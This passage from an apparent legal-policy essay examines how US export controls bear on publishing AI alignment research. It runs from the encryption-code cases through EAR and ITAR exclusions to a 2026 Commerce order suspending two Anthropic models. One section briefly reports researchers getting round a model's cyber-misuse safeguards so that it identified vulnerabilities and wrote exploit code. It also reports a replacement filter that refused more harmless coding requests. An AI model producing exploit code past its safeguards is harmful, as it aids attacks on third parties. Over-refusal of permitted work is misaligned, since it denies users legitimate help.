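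Fletcher answered that Bernstein had supplied extensive expert evidence of expressive use and the government had supplied none against it. This is a good reply about cryptographers, but Nelson was thinking of everyone who receives the code. Nelson's argument seems strong for a popular program such as PGP, which most people ran without reading, but weak for Snuffle, which no one could use to send a secret message without writing more code. His remedy would also have been slow. Nearly seven years had already passed since Bernstein first asked whether he could publish, and each later author might have needed a separate lawsuit.

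Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion with reservations. He agreed that programmers communicate in source code, but he also saw merit in Nelson's view of the code's function and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

### Why Bernstein is not binding precedent

The government asked for a rehearing by a larger panel, normally eleven judges in the Ninth Circuit. On 30 September 1999 Chief Judge Hug (1999) announced that a majority of the court's eligible judges had agreed, and his order withdrew the three-judge opinion. The rehearing never took place. After Commerce created its exception for public source code, the appeals court sent the case back to Patel in April 2000.

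Bernstein is therefore not binding appellate precedent, although people often cite it as if it were. Lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) worked on the case, and the summary on EFF's case page reports the 1999 victory without mentioning the withdrawal. Lawyers can still use Fletcher's arguments, and a judge may find them convincing.

In January 2002 Bernstein filed a new complaint, arguing that the relaxed rules were still too burdensome. By then his earlier victories were of limited use. In *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, an August 2002 brief, the government's lawyers argued that Patel's 1997 decision had superseded her ruling on the ITAR, and the Commerce rules behind the 1997 decision had since changed.

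At a hearing that October, the Justice Department's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, promised that the government would not enforce several parts of the rules. *Crypto case on indefinite hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reports him saying that regulators did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Politech, a mailing list on technology and politics, reported that the government also promised to treat assembly language, which is very close to object code, as source code.

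Patel relied on these promises and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* gives lack of standing as the ground, meaning that Bernstein had not shown the kind of personal injury needed to sue. He could return to court if the government made a concrete threat to enforce the rules against him.

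Bernstein's lawyers complained that officials had kept changing the regulations to derail the case, Information Security News reported. The complaint does not fit the 1996 transfer, which came before Patel struck down the ITAR entry. The later changes did let the government avoid a final appellate ruling, but they also gave Bernstein most of what he wanted. Brockmeier (2003), in *Bernstein wins, sort of*, worried that other programmers still had no protection from prosecution. He overstated the danger, because the exception for public source code applied to them too, but they could not rely on the promises made at the hearing as they could on a court ruling. Alignment researchers who challenged a publication rule could likewise win permission to publish without establishing a right to do so.

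### Karn: the same code in a book and on a diskette

Karn's case tested the difference between print and electronic media more cleanly. In February 1994 he asked the State Department about Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which has source code for many ciphers in its final part. Officials replied within three weeks that the book was not subject to the ITAR. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a defense article. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued in September 1995.

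In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) rejected all of Karn's claims on 22 March 1996, less than four weeks before Patel's first ruling. Like Patel, Richey held that he could not review the classification but could hear constitutional arguments. Without deciding whether source code is speech, he assumed that the First Amendment covered the diskette, which also contained explanatory comments for human readers, and asked whether the government could restrict it anyway. A footnote describes source code as merely a way of commanding a computer, which suggests that he doubted the assumption.

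Richey used the test from the draft-card case, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). A restriction passes if:

- the government has the constitutional power to impose it;
- it furthers an important or substantial interest;
- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression;
- it limits speech no more than it needs to.

Judges call this intermediate scrutiny. It is much easier for the government to satisfy than the rules on prior restraint.

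The government said it wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their communications. Richey accepted that this aim had nothing to do with any ideas on the diskette. Karn objected that the ciphers were already available abroad, or were so weak that the NSA could break them. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and refused to examine it. He thought it was enough that foreigners would have more encryption products to choose from without the rule. He also found it rational to treat the book differently because, as Karn conceded, its code took more work to use. But both sides agreed that even the diskette's code could not encrypt a message until someone wrote extra routines and compiled it.

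Richey and Patel reached different results largely because Richey examined the government's reason for restricting the code, while Patel, in her December ruling, examined the power that a licensing system gives to officials. A good reason for the restriction is not enough to make such a system constitutional. Karn made his prior restraint claim only against the ITAR's separate rules on technical data, which Richey held had not been applied to him. Richey therefore never tested the diskette's licence requirement against the Freedman safeguards.

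In 1997 an appeals court sent Karn's case back to the district court after control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department. The next year Karn's lawyers at Venable (1998) told the district court that they still relied on their First Amendment arguments. They also told it about a new ruling against Junger that expressly disagreed with Judge Patel's ruling in Bernstein.

### Junger: protected speech, but a more lenient test

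Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption code on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were on the control list. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but he would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained listed software.

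In July 1998, District Judge James Gwin ruled against Junger. He held that encryption code is "inherently functional" and that people overwhelmingly export it to transfer its function. Judge Nelson relied heavily on this ruling in his Bernstein dissent the following year.

On 4 April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, unanimously reversed Gwin's decision. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) wrote that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. He noted that most people cannot read a musical score, but musicians communicate through scores, and the Constitution protects music. The American Civil Liberties Union called the decision a legal first, but Politech (2000) pointed out that the Ninth Circuit had ruled the same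 way earlier, though its decision no longer stood.

Martin thought the function of code mattered to how far the government may regulate it, but not to whether it is speech. He described a stricter form of intermediate scrutiny than Richey had applied, in which the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them "in a direct and material way". A judge applying this test to Karn's diskette would have had to consider whether the same ciphers were already available abroad. Martin also accepted that national security can outweigh the interest in speech, and said that the evidence before him did not settle which should prevail.

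Commerce amended its regulations after the Sixth Circuit heard argument, so the court returned the case to Gwin to decide whether Junger could still bring a facial challenge. It did not strike down any rule, apply the Freedman safeguards or decide whether the licence requirement was a prior restraint. *Junger* is therefore firm authority that source code is protected speech, but much weaker on how far a government may restrict it.

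Courts elsewhere still quote the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), for example in *Green v. Department of Justice*, a challenge to a copyright law. But establishing that code is speech does not guarantee winning the case. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that computer code can be speech but upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program to decrypt DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. However, that was a court order made after a trial, not a requirement to get an official's permission before publishing.

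In the table, "persuasive only" means that other judges may adopt the reasoning but do not have to.

| Ruling | Holding | Force today |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn*, district court in Washington, DC, March 1996 | The government may control a diskette while leaving the same code free in a book; assumes without deciding that the code is speech | Persuasive only; an appeals court returned the case in 1997 |
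| *Bernstein*, district court in California, April 1996 | Source code is speech, and courts can hear constitutional challenges to the ITAR | Persuasive only |
| *Bernstein*, same court, December 1996 | The ITAR's encryption entry is an unconstitutional prior restraint | Persuasive only; Commerce has since taken over non-military encryption |
| *Bernstein*, same court, August 1997 | The Commerce encryption rules are an unconstitutional prior restraint | Persuasive only; Commerce later changed the rules |
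| *Junger*, district court in Ohio, July 1998 | Encryption source code is too functional for First Amendment protection | None on this point; reversed in 2000 |
| *Bernstein*, Ninth Circuit, May 1999 | Licensing encryption source code under the Commerce rules is an unconstitutional prior restraint | Not precedent; withdrawn in September 1999 |
| *Junger*, Sixth Circuit, April 2000 | The First Amendment protects source code, but its function counts when courts judge a regulation | Binding on federal district courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee; persuasive elsewhere |
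| *Bernstein*, district court in California, 2003 | No concrete threat of enforcement, so no decision on the relaxed rules | Leaves their constitutionality undecided; Bernstein may sue again if threatened |

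## Is the paper outside export control already?

Bernstein needed the First Amendment because the regulations denied encryption software the exclusions that keep most other published research outside export control. Alignment researchers can rely on those exclusions. If they qualify, they need no licence and don't have to ask or notify anyone. Researchers who publish openly usually qualify, but a single clause in a funding contract may remove the protection before they publish.

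### Where the exclusion came from

*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 physics editorial, traces the dispute over controls on scientific communication to a 1976 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. In 1982, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of whether scientific information needed controls. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the study panel. The panel found that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

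The Reagan administration cited this finding three years later in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict. Its policy is that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

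If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the directive makes classification the way to impose it. An agency must decide whether the work should be classified before it awards a grant, and must review its grants periodically after that. It may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". This stops officials from funding open research and then objecting to the results on vaguer grounds than classification.

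The editorial called the directive a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was warier and found a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum to the Cabinet. The exception for statutes is wide, since the Arms Export Control Act is a statute and Congress can pass others. COGR, an association of research universities, noted in 2001 that Congress had moved all satellites, including research satellites and their data, out of the Commerce Department's control. Universities that built scientific instruments for space then had to work under the stricter military rules.

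NSDD-189 is still in force, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). But it covers only federally funded work, and a president could withdraw it. The EAR protect researchers more directly, and they also apply the same idea to privately funded research.

### The test, step by step

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* contains both exclusions. In outline, authors can work through them as follows:

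1. Is it published? Section 734.7 covers technology and software that the public can get "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". If the authors have put it on an open website, they can normally stop here.
2. If it is not published, does it come from fundamental research? Section 734.8 defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community".
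3. Do the researchers intend to publish it, and are they free to? They must not have accepted restrictions on the research for proprietary or national security reasons.
4. Will anyone review it first? Some reviews are harmless, but a general right to refuse publication is not.
5. Did the researchers use controlled material that someone else supplied? The exclusion covers the results of research but not controlled technology or software that goes into it.

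Publication has a broad meaning in step 1. Under section 734.7 (*Published*) in the Code of Federal Regulations, work can be published through libraries, open subscriptions or conferences that the interested public can attend. A manuscript, dataset or algorithm that is not yet public also counts as published when its author submits it to co-authors, editors or reviewers, at home or abroad, intending it to become public if they accept it. The same applies when the author submits it to the organisers of an open conference or to researchers conducting fundamental research.

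Besides encryption software, section 734.7 keeps certain files for making guns under the EAR even when they are published. It covers software or technology for producing a controlled firearm, or its frame or receiver, if someone posts it online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Officials have therefore already narrowed the exclusion for published material once since the encryption disputes, but only for these ready-to-use files, not for explanations of how guns work.

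Step 2 does not depend on where the research happens or who pays for it. A company laboratory can do fundamental research, and so can someone with no employer. The definition also no longer includes NSDD-189's explicit contrast between fundamental research and industrial development, so research aimed at a product can qualify if people in the field ordinarily publish that kind of work and the researchers remain free to publish theirs.

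In step 4, a sponsor may check a draft to protect patent rights, if the check causes only a temporary delay. It may also check that the researchers have not inadvertently disclosed proprietary information it gave them. Each check must be "solely" for its stated purpose, so a sponsor that can also block unwelcome findings has more power than step 4 allows. Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres may go through their employer's own clearance system.

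Authors also keep the exclusion if they volunteer for government review and release the work in line with the outcome. Officials could therefore set up a voluntary review scheme for alignment papers, like Inman's in the 1980s, without taking away the authors' exclusion. An author who ignored the reviewers' advice, as Inman's scheme allowed, would have a less certain claim to the exclusion until the paper was public.

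Some government grants contain specific national security controls, such as a right to withhold permission to publish or a rule against sharing unpublished results with people who aren't US citizens. Work under such a grant qualifies for the fundamental research exclusion only once the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish. A general reminder that export laws exist, or that the government may classify information, does not count as a specific control.

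Step 5 is easy to overlook because a project with unrestricted results can still have restricted inputs. The University of Hawaii warns its researchers that foreign colleagues may be allowed to see a project's results but not the data a sponsor supplied for it.

The exclusion applies even to some collaborations with organisations on the BIS Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. It includes several Chinese universities. According to a published answer from BIS, the list's licence requirements do not apply if the collaboration stays within fundamental research.

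### The narrower military version

The ITAR's "public domain" exemption has its own version of the fundamental research rule, now section 120.34(a)(8) of title 22 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Public domain*, 2022). The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) reorganised the definitions that September, and some university guides still cite the old number, 120.11.

| | EAR, sections 734.7 and 734.8 | ITAR, section 120.34 |
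|---|---|---|
| Who can do fundamental research | Anyone, including companies | Accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States |
| Conferences | Open meetings anywhere | Open meetings in the United States |
| Posting on a public website | Expressly counts as publication | Not listed; public release "in any form" needs approval from the relevant government department |
| Sending a draft to foreign reviewers | Expressly covered if the author means to publish | Not listed |

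The approval requirement is the most important of these differences. Authors can remove their work from EAR control by publishing it, but under the ITAR, uploading controlled technical data without approval may itself be a violation.

The ITAR apply only if the work concerns something on the Munitions List. A general method for changing how a chatbot treats a topic does not seem to be military technical data. A version that a university developed under contract for a military drone's control system could be, even if the mathematics were the same.

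### Applying the test to the invented project

Once the company researcher and the foreign student in the invented project post their paper on a public website, it counts as published under section 734.7 and is outside the EAR. Neither the student's nationality nor the possibility that a censor will read the paper changes this.

The paper's status is harder to determine in the months before publication. The student's side of the work probably qualifies as fundamental research if the university has accepted no restrictions. The company researcher's employer, however, may want to keep good methods to itself. Until 2016, the EAR had a separate paragraph on corporate research. Under that paragraph, corporate research became fundamental when, and to the extent that, the company's researchers were free to publish it without restriction or delay for proprietary reasons (Code of Federal Regulations,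 2013). The present rule has no such paragraph, but its general requirement of freedom to publish leads to much the same result.

Suppose the company has said nothing about publication and normally decides whether to publish once a project is finished. The researcher may intend to publish, but can hardly claim to be free to do so. If the method were on the control list, explaining it to the student before the company decides could be an unlicensed deemed export. The company could avoid most of this risk by agreeing at the outset that the results may be published, and by limiting its review to patents and any proprietary information it contributed.

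The authors can email the manuscript to a co-author in Shanghai or a journal in London, since section 734.7 lists foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers as permitted recipients. An older set of official answers, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, likewise stated that authors needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal's editors. The list in section 734.7 does not include a friend at a foreign company who only wants an early look. To send the draft to that friend, the authors would have to rely on section 734.8, which depends on whether they intend to publish and are free to do so, not on who receives the draft.

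Both exclusions cover software as well as technology, so the training code can also be outside export control if it is released without restrictions on passing it on. An ordinary open-source licence meets this condition. A download page that requires users to promise not to share the files probably does not, which is awkward for researchers who want to limit misuse by vetting who gets their code.

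How the EAR classify weights is less clear. If weights count as software or technology, publishing them removes them from control, as with the code. If they are information outside the definition of technology, the EAR do not cover them at all. Openly published weights are uncontrolled under the present text on either reading, although officials may be more inclined to create a new exception for weights than for prose.

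If the authors modified a model that anyone can download and pass on, their inputs were already public. If the company lent the student an unreleased model, the exclusion for research results does not cover that loan, and publishing the paper later would not remove the original model's weights from export control.

**A method kept secret and published later.** If the company decides to keep the method secret for a year for commercial advantage, the method is subject to the EAR from the time of that decision. When the company lifts all its restrictions, results that came from fundamental research qualify for the exclusion again, and publication also puts them under section 734.7. The change does not appear to be retroactive, so it would not excuse an unlicensed release during the secret year.

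Uploading the paper could itself count as exporting technology that was controlled the day before. This seems not to be a problem for fundamental research, because the company first lifts the restrictions, which takes the results outside the EAR, and then uploads them. For product development that nobody in the field ordinarily publishes, the company would have to rely on section 734.7 alone. That section treats technology as published once it "has been made available to the public", and does not explicitly discuss the moment of upload. But unlike the ITAR's provision on public release, it requires no prior approval, so the natural reading is that the company may publish.

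Work that falls outside both exclusions and is not on the Commerce Control List goes into a residual category called EAR99, and people can send EAR99 items freely to most destinations. No entry on the list seems to describe alignment methods in general, so for now a mistake about whether an exclusion applies would often have no practical consequence. It would matter a great deal if officials added such an entry.

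### How researchers lose the exclusion

The SUNY Research Foundation's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions*, guidance for New York's state university, lists contract terms that may void the exclusion regardless of who the sponsor is. They include conditions on publication, required sponsor approval, controls on foreign nationals, and limits on access to the research. The guidance also lists prepublication review in general, which is stricter than the EAR.

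The University of South Florida's *Export Control Exclusions* tells staff that the fundamental research exclusion fails if either the university or the investigator accepts a restriction on publication. A professor who privately signs a confidentiality agreement with a sponsor, or promises over email to hold back a result, can therefore lose the exclusion even if the university's contract contains no such restriction. The university's export control staff may never learn of the agreement or promise.

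Limits on researchers' nationality are a problem even if the contract allows everyone to publish. A sponsor worried about foreign access might ask that only US citizens work on a project. If the university accepts, it may bring unpublished results under export controls and then have to restrict access to them.

Some funders and laboratories may also want to review alignment papers for misuse, and to withhold a method that would help a censor or a terrorist. The EAR's definition of fundamental research refers only to restrictions accepted for proprietary or national security reasons, and a private funder's ethical concerns may be neither. But researchers must also be free to publish the results "without restriction", and the reviews that the EAR accepts do not include a veto over dangerous findings. Researchers who agreed to such a veto would probably lose the exclusion until the funder cleared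 the paper, so it would be safer for the funder to give only advice that they could ignore.

### The prosecution of John Reece Roth

The best-known criminal case about university research and export controls involved restrictions of this kind. Roth, the University of Tennessee professor convicted over a deemed export, studied plasma, an electrically charged gas. He was a minority owner of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a local company run partly by his former student Daniel Sherman. In 2004 the Air Force hired the company to design plasma devices that could help steer small military drones, and Roth consulted on the project.

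Judge Martin, who wrote the *Junger* opinion, also wrote the appeal ruling in Roth's case, *United States v. Roth* (2011). According to the ruling, Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase was subject to export controls. The contract also barred foreign nationals from the work. Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants, one American and one Chinese. He and Sherman agreed that the American would handle controlled data at the company, while the Chinese student, Xin Dai, would work at the university without it. The separation failed, and Dai eventually received the project's weekly reports.

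Roth later wanted to replace Dai with an Iranian student, who had already had access to a test device built for the project. When the university's export control officer looked into this, Roth told her that the project was military but that the subject of the research was in the public domain. She concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it on an upcoming lecture trip to China. In May 2006 he took a printed report, as well as a flash drive and a laptop that held controlled files. Nobody opened the electronic files there, but he had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account.

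In September 2008, he was convicted of conspiracy, fifteen export offences and wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

On appeal, Roth argued that the data wasn't military because the project would test the devices on a commercially available aircraft first. Martin rejected this because the final aim was a military drone, and the controls apply to every stage of such a project. Roth had published on the underlying physics, but open papers on a subject don't exempt new data produced under a restricted contract. An alignment researcher who publishes a general method and then adapts it for a weapons programme can expect the same distinction between the published work and the new work.

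The case gives ordinary academics little reason to fear prison. Martin held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The trial judge had told jurors that they could not convict Roth for a mistake or for conduct he believed in good faith was lawful. Roth had signed the restrictions and ignored repeated warnings.

### Pressure from research-security rules

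Since 2025, members of Congress and federal agencies have put more pressure on university research with foreign partners, especially Chinese ones. So far they have mostly restricted funding and partnerships, and have not changed the fundamental research exclusion.

One such restriction is Section 215 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which extends for a year a limit on Pentagon funding for fundamental research done with certain Russian and Chinese institutions. The limit applies to people who receive support from organisations on the Pentagon's "1286 list" of problematic foreign institutions, according to *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, a summary by the Association of American Universities. The American Institute of Physics notes that the Pentagon can still grant waivers case by case.

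The Pentagon has also used its existing power over funding by ordering 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money, as *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reported in October. In a press release, *Moolenaar* (2026), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party credited these reviews with ending more than 80 collaborations. According to Newsroom America, the department's own phrase was "termination-related actions", which may include steps short of ending a project.

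Several stronger proposals have not become law:

- The SAFE Research Act would have barred federal research agencies from supporting researchers who collaborate with "foreign adversaries". The House put it in its version of the defence bill, but negotiators left it out. The University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025) explains that it looked back five years and counted joint work with some foreign graduate students, and even some conference participation, as collaboration.
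- The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both chambers in September 2025, would deny federal funds for fundamental research with a broad class of foreign institutions, including Chinese universities that support defence work.
- A dropped amendment to the same defence bill would have made universities track some researchers after they left, if the researchers had done Pentagon-funded work relating to items under dual-use controls.

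John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman and the sponsor of the SAFE Research Act, argues that such collaborations strengthen China's military at American taxpayers' expense. Two university associations replied that Americans gain more from many collaborations, including some with China, than they would from ending them, AIP reports. Both claims could be true of different projects, but the SAFE Research Act would have distinguished poorly between such projects because it depended so heavily on who the collaborators were.

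None of these measures would put a published paper under the EAR. If the hypothetical student came from a country Congress was worried about, a federally funded supervisor could have lost their grants under the SAFE Research Act, but everyone would still have been free to post the paper. A company that funded its own research would have faced much less risk.

Research-security policy can still narrow the exclusion through the terms of individual grants, without any change to export regulations. Mayer Brown expects more grants to require security plans, disclosures about staff and monitoring after the award. Disclosing a collaborator's background does not restrict publication, but researchers who accept a grant that bans foreign participants or lets the agency block papers may lose the exclusion until they have met those conditions.

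The wording of section 734.8 has not changed since 2016. The official text of August 2026 cites only the rule of 3 June 2016 as the section's source and lists no amendments to it, although it lists three to section 734.7. The wording also matches the January 2023 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips amends other provisions of Part 734, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary mentions no change to section 734.7 or 734.8.

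## Which legal powers could reach a paper?

The exclusion that protects published work is in Commerce's own regulations, so Commerce could narrow it without Congress. Other departments have their own powers. The table compares what each power could do to the paper in the invented alignment project. It leaves aside the First Amendment, which could invalidate a restriction the statutes allow.

| Power | What officials can do with it | Could it stop the paper? |
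|---|---|---|
| New entry on the Commerce Control List | Require a licence to export a described technology | Only if Commerce also narrowed the published exclusion |
| Interim control on emerging technology | Require a licence before a permanent rule exists | Same limit |
| "Is informed" letter | Tell one company that a named export needs a licence | Perhaps, if it arrived before publication |
| Munitions List entry (ITAR) | Require approval before public release | Yes, for the company researcher, if the method counted as military |
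| Sanctions | Forbid dealings with named countries or people | Probably not, because the law exempts information |
| Invention secrecy order | Forbid a patent applicant to disclose an invention | Only if someone applied for a patent |
| Classification | Keep government information secret | No, for privately produced research outside the nuclear field |
| Grant or contract condition | Make approval or secrecy a price of funding | Only if the authors or their employers accepted it |
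| New statute | Whatever Congress writes | Yes |

### A new entry on the control list

The closest precedent for an entry on alignment methods is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created entry 4E091 for model weights. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), the entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. 10,000 chips, each running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform that many.

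Companies needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, with an exception for organisations that met security conditions and were based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories. Officials would refuse other applications by default. The rule also applied to weights that foreigners produced abroad using advanced chips subject to American controls.

The entry did not cover published weights, however much computing had gone into training them. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have narrowed the control. It covered weights but not explanations of how to train or align a model. Even under this control, the most ambitious the United States has written for AI models, the invented project's researchers could have published their paper, code and weights.

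Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would rescind the rule.

An entry for alignment methods written on the same pattern would restrict private transfers but not published papers. To control published papers, BIS would also have to add an exception to section 734.7, as it has for encryption software and gun files. BIS could act quickly. Its rule on remote access to chips went on public display on November 16, 2026, and took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster. Concern about states that censor would also have a precedent in these regulations, since the Diffusion Rule required officials to consider human rights when they reviewed some chip exports.

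BIS can also control an item temporarily, under a holding category numbered 0Y521, before it settles on a permanent entry. In January 2020 it used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the category again to tell developers which AI models it is concerned about. A temporary entry would leave out published work in the same way as a permanent one.

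### Interim controls and letters to one company

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) also lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). ECRA defines technology broadly enough to include the contents of a scientific paper, but these controls operate through the EAR, so the exclusion for published information still applies.

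Commerce can act faster with an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that ECRA allows these letters for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it issued a public rule. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR also allows them when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Commerce relied on that section in June 2026, when it sent Anthropic the letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

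### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

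Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that it had found only a narrow weakness. In its own tests, every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If those tests were sound, the order denied foreigners very little they could not get elsewhere.

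The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply, but that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company shut both models down for all users within hours.

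Lutnick cited section 744.22 and ECRA's provision on interim controls, both awkward grounds for such a broad order. Section 744.22 deals with military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order also covered people such as a Canadian programmer or one of Anthropic's foreign engineers in California.

The interim-control provision raised a procedural question. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they understood the statute to require. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through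 the process that BIS uses for licence applications. He may be right about letters in general, but that does not settle whether Commerce could skip the steps for identifying an emerging technology.

### What exactly was the export?

Commerce could have been trying to control the models' weights, their answers or any use of the models, and each theory leads to a different result. Rozenshtein considers the weights the easiest fit because they are an identifiable piece of technology. But the weights never left Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would have affected foreign employees who worked with them, but not ordinary users.

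A model's answers can count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote the information. It describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute, working with an ITAR expert, asked plain questions of models from four American developers. Each model produced information likely to count as controlled military data in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were accurate, so the test is better evidence of the legal risk than of the military one.

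This theory could justify controls on particular answers, but the June order also blocked answers such as recipes and tax advice. Mayer Brown adds that Lutnick's letter did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop, produce or use.

Under the theory, whether the EAR covers an explanation would also depend on where it appears. A chatbot's answer goes to one person, so it does not count as published merely because anyone may use the chatbot. The same explanation on an open website would be outside the EAR.

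The remaining claim, that any use of the model is an export, contradicts BIS's earlier opinions on remote software. As Harvard Law Review points out, BIS also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency already has, but BIS had publicly denied having this one. Commerce would probably have struggled to defend the order in court.

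The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could argue that the EAR exclude widely disseminated software. This defence seems weak, because millions of people could use Fable 5 but none could obtain a copy.

### How the dispute ended

On 26 June a further letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5's users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests for help with code more often.

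The only lawsuit came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, employed developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and asked a judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Its complaint in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* argued that:

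- the order went beyond ECRA and the main sanctions statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026);
- no entry on the control list covered access to an AI model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*;
- the model and its answers were "informational materials", which sanctions law exempts.

Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. No judge ruled on any of these arguments. As in the encryption cases, the government changed its position before a court could set a binding limit.

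The order named two models and left Anthropic's other models available. It did not restrict published research, including papers on how the company had trained or tested any of its models, so people abroad could still read and use its published alignment methods.

### What a letter could do to an unpublished paper

A similar letter could have more effect on an unpublished paper. Suppose the company has kept the alignment method secret, so that the EAR apply to it, and BIS then requires a licence for any export of it. Posting the paper would make the method available abroad. The company could argue that publication takes the method outside the EAR at the moment of upload, but few companies would test that argument when they could face criminal penalties.

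The letter would not bind the student, who had not received it, and if the student's work qualified as fundamental research, the EAR would not apply to it in any case. So BIS could stop one author from publishing while the other remained free to publish much of the same method. Section 744.22 would also be a poor basis for a letter about censorship, because the customers for a censorship method would mostly be internet regulators and chatbot companies, not military intelligence.

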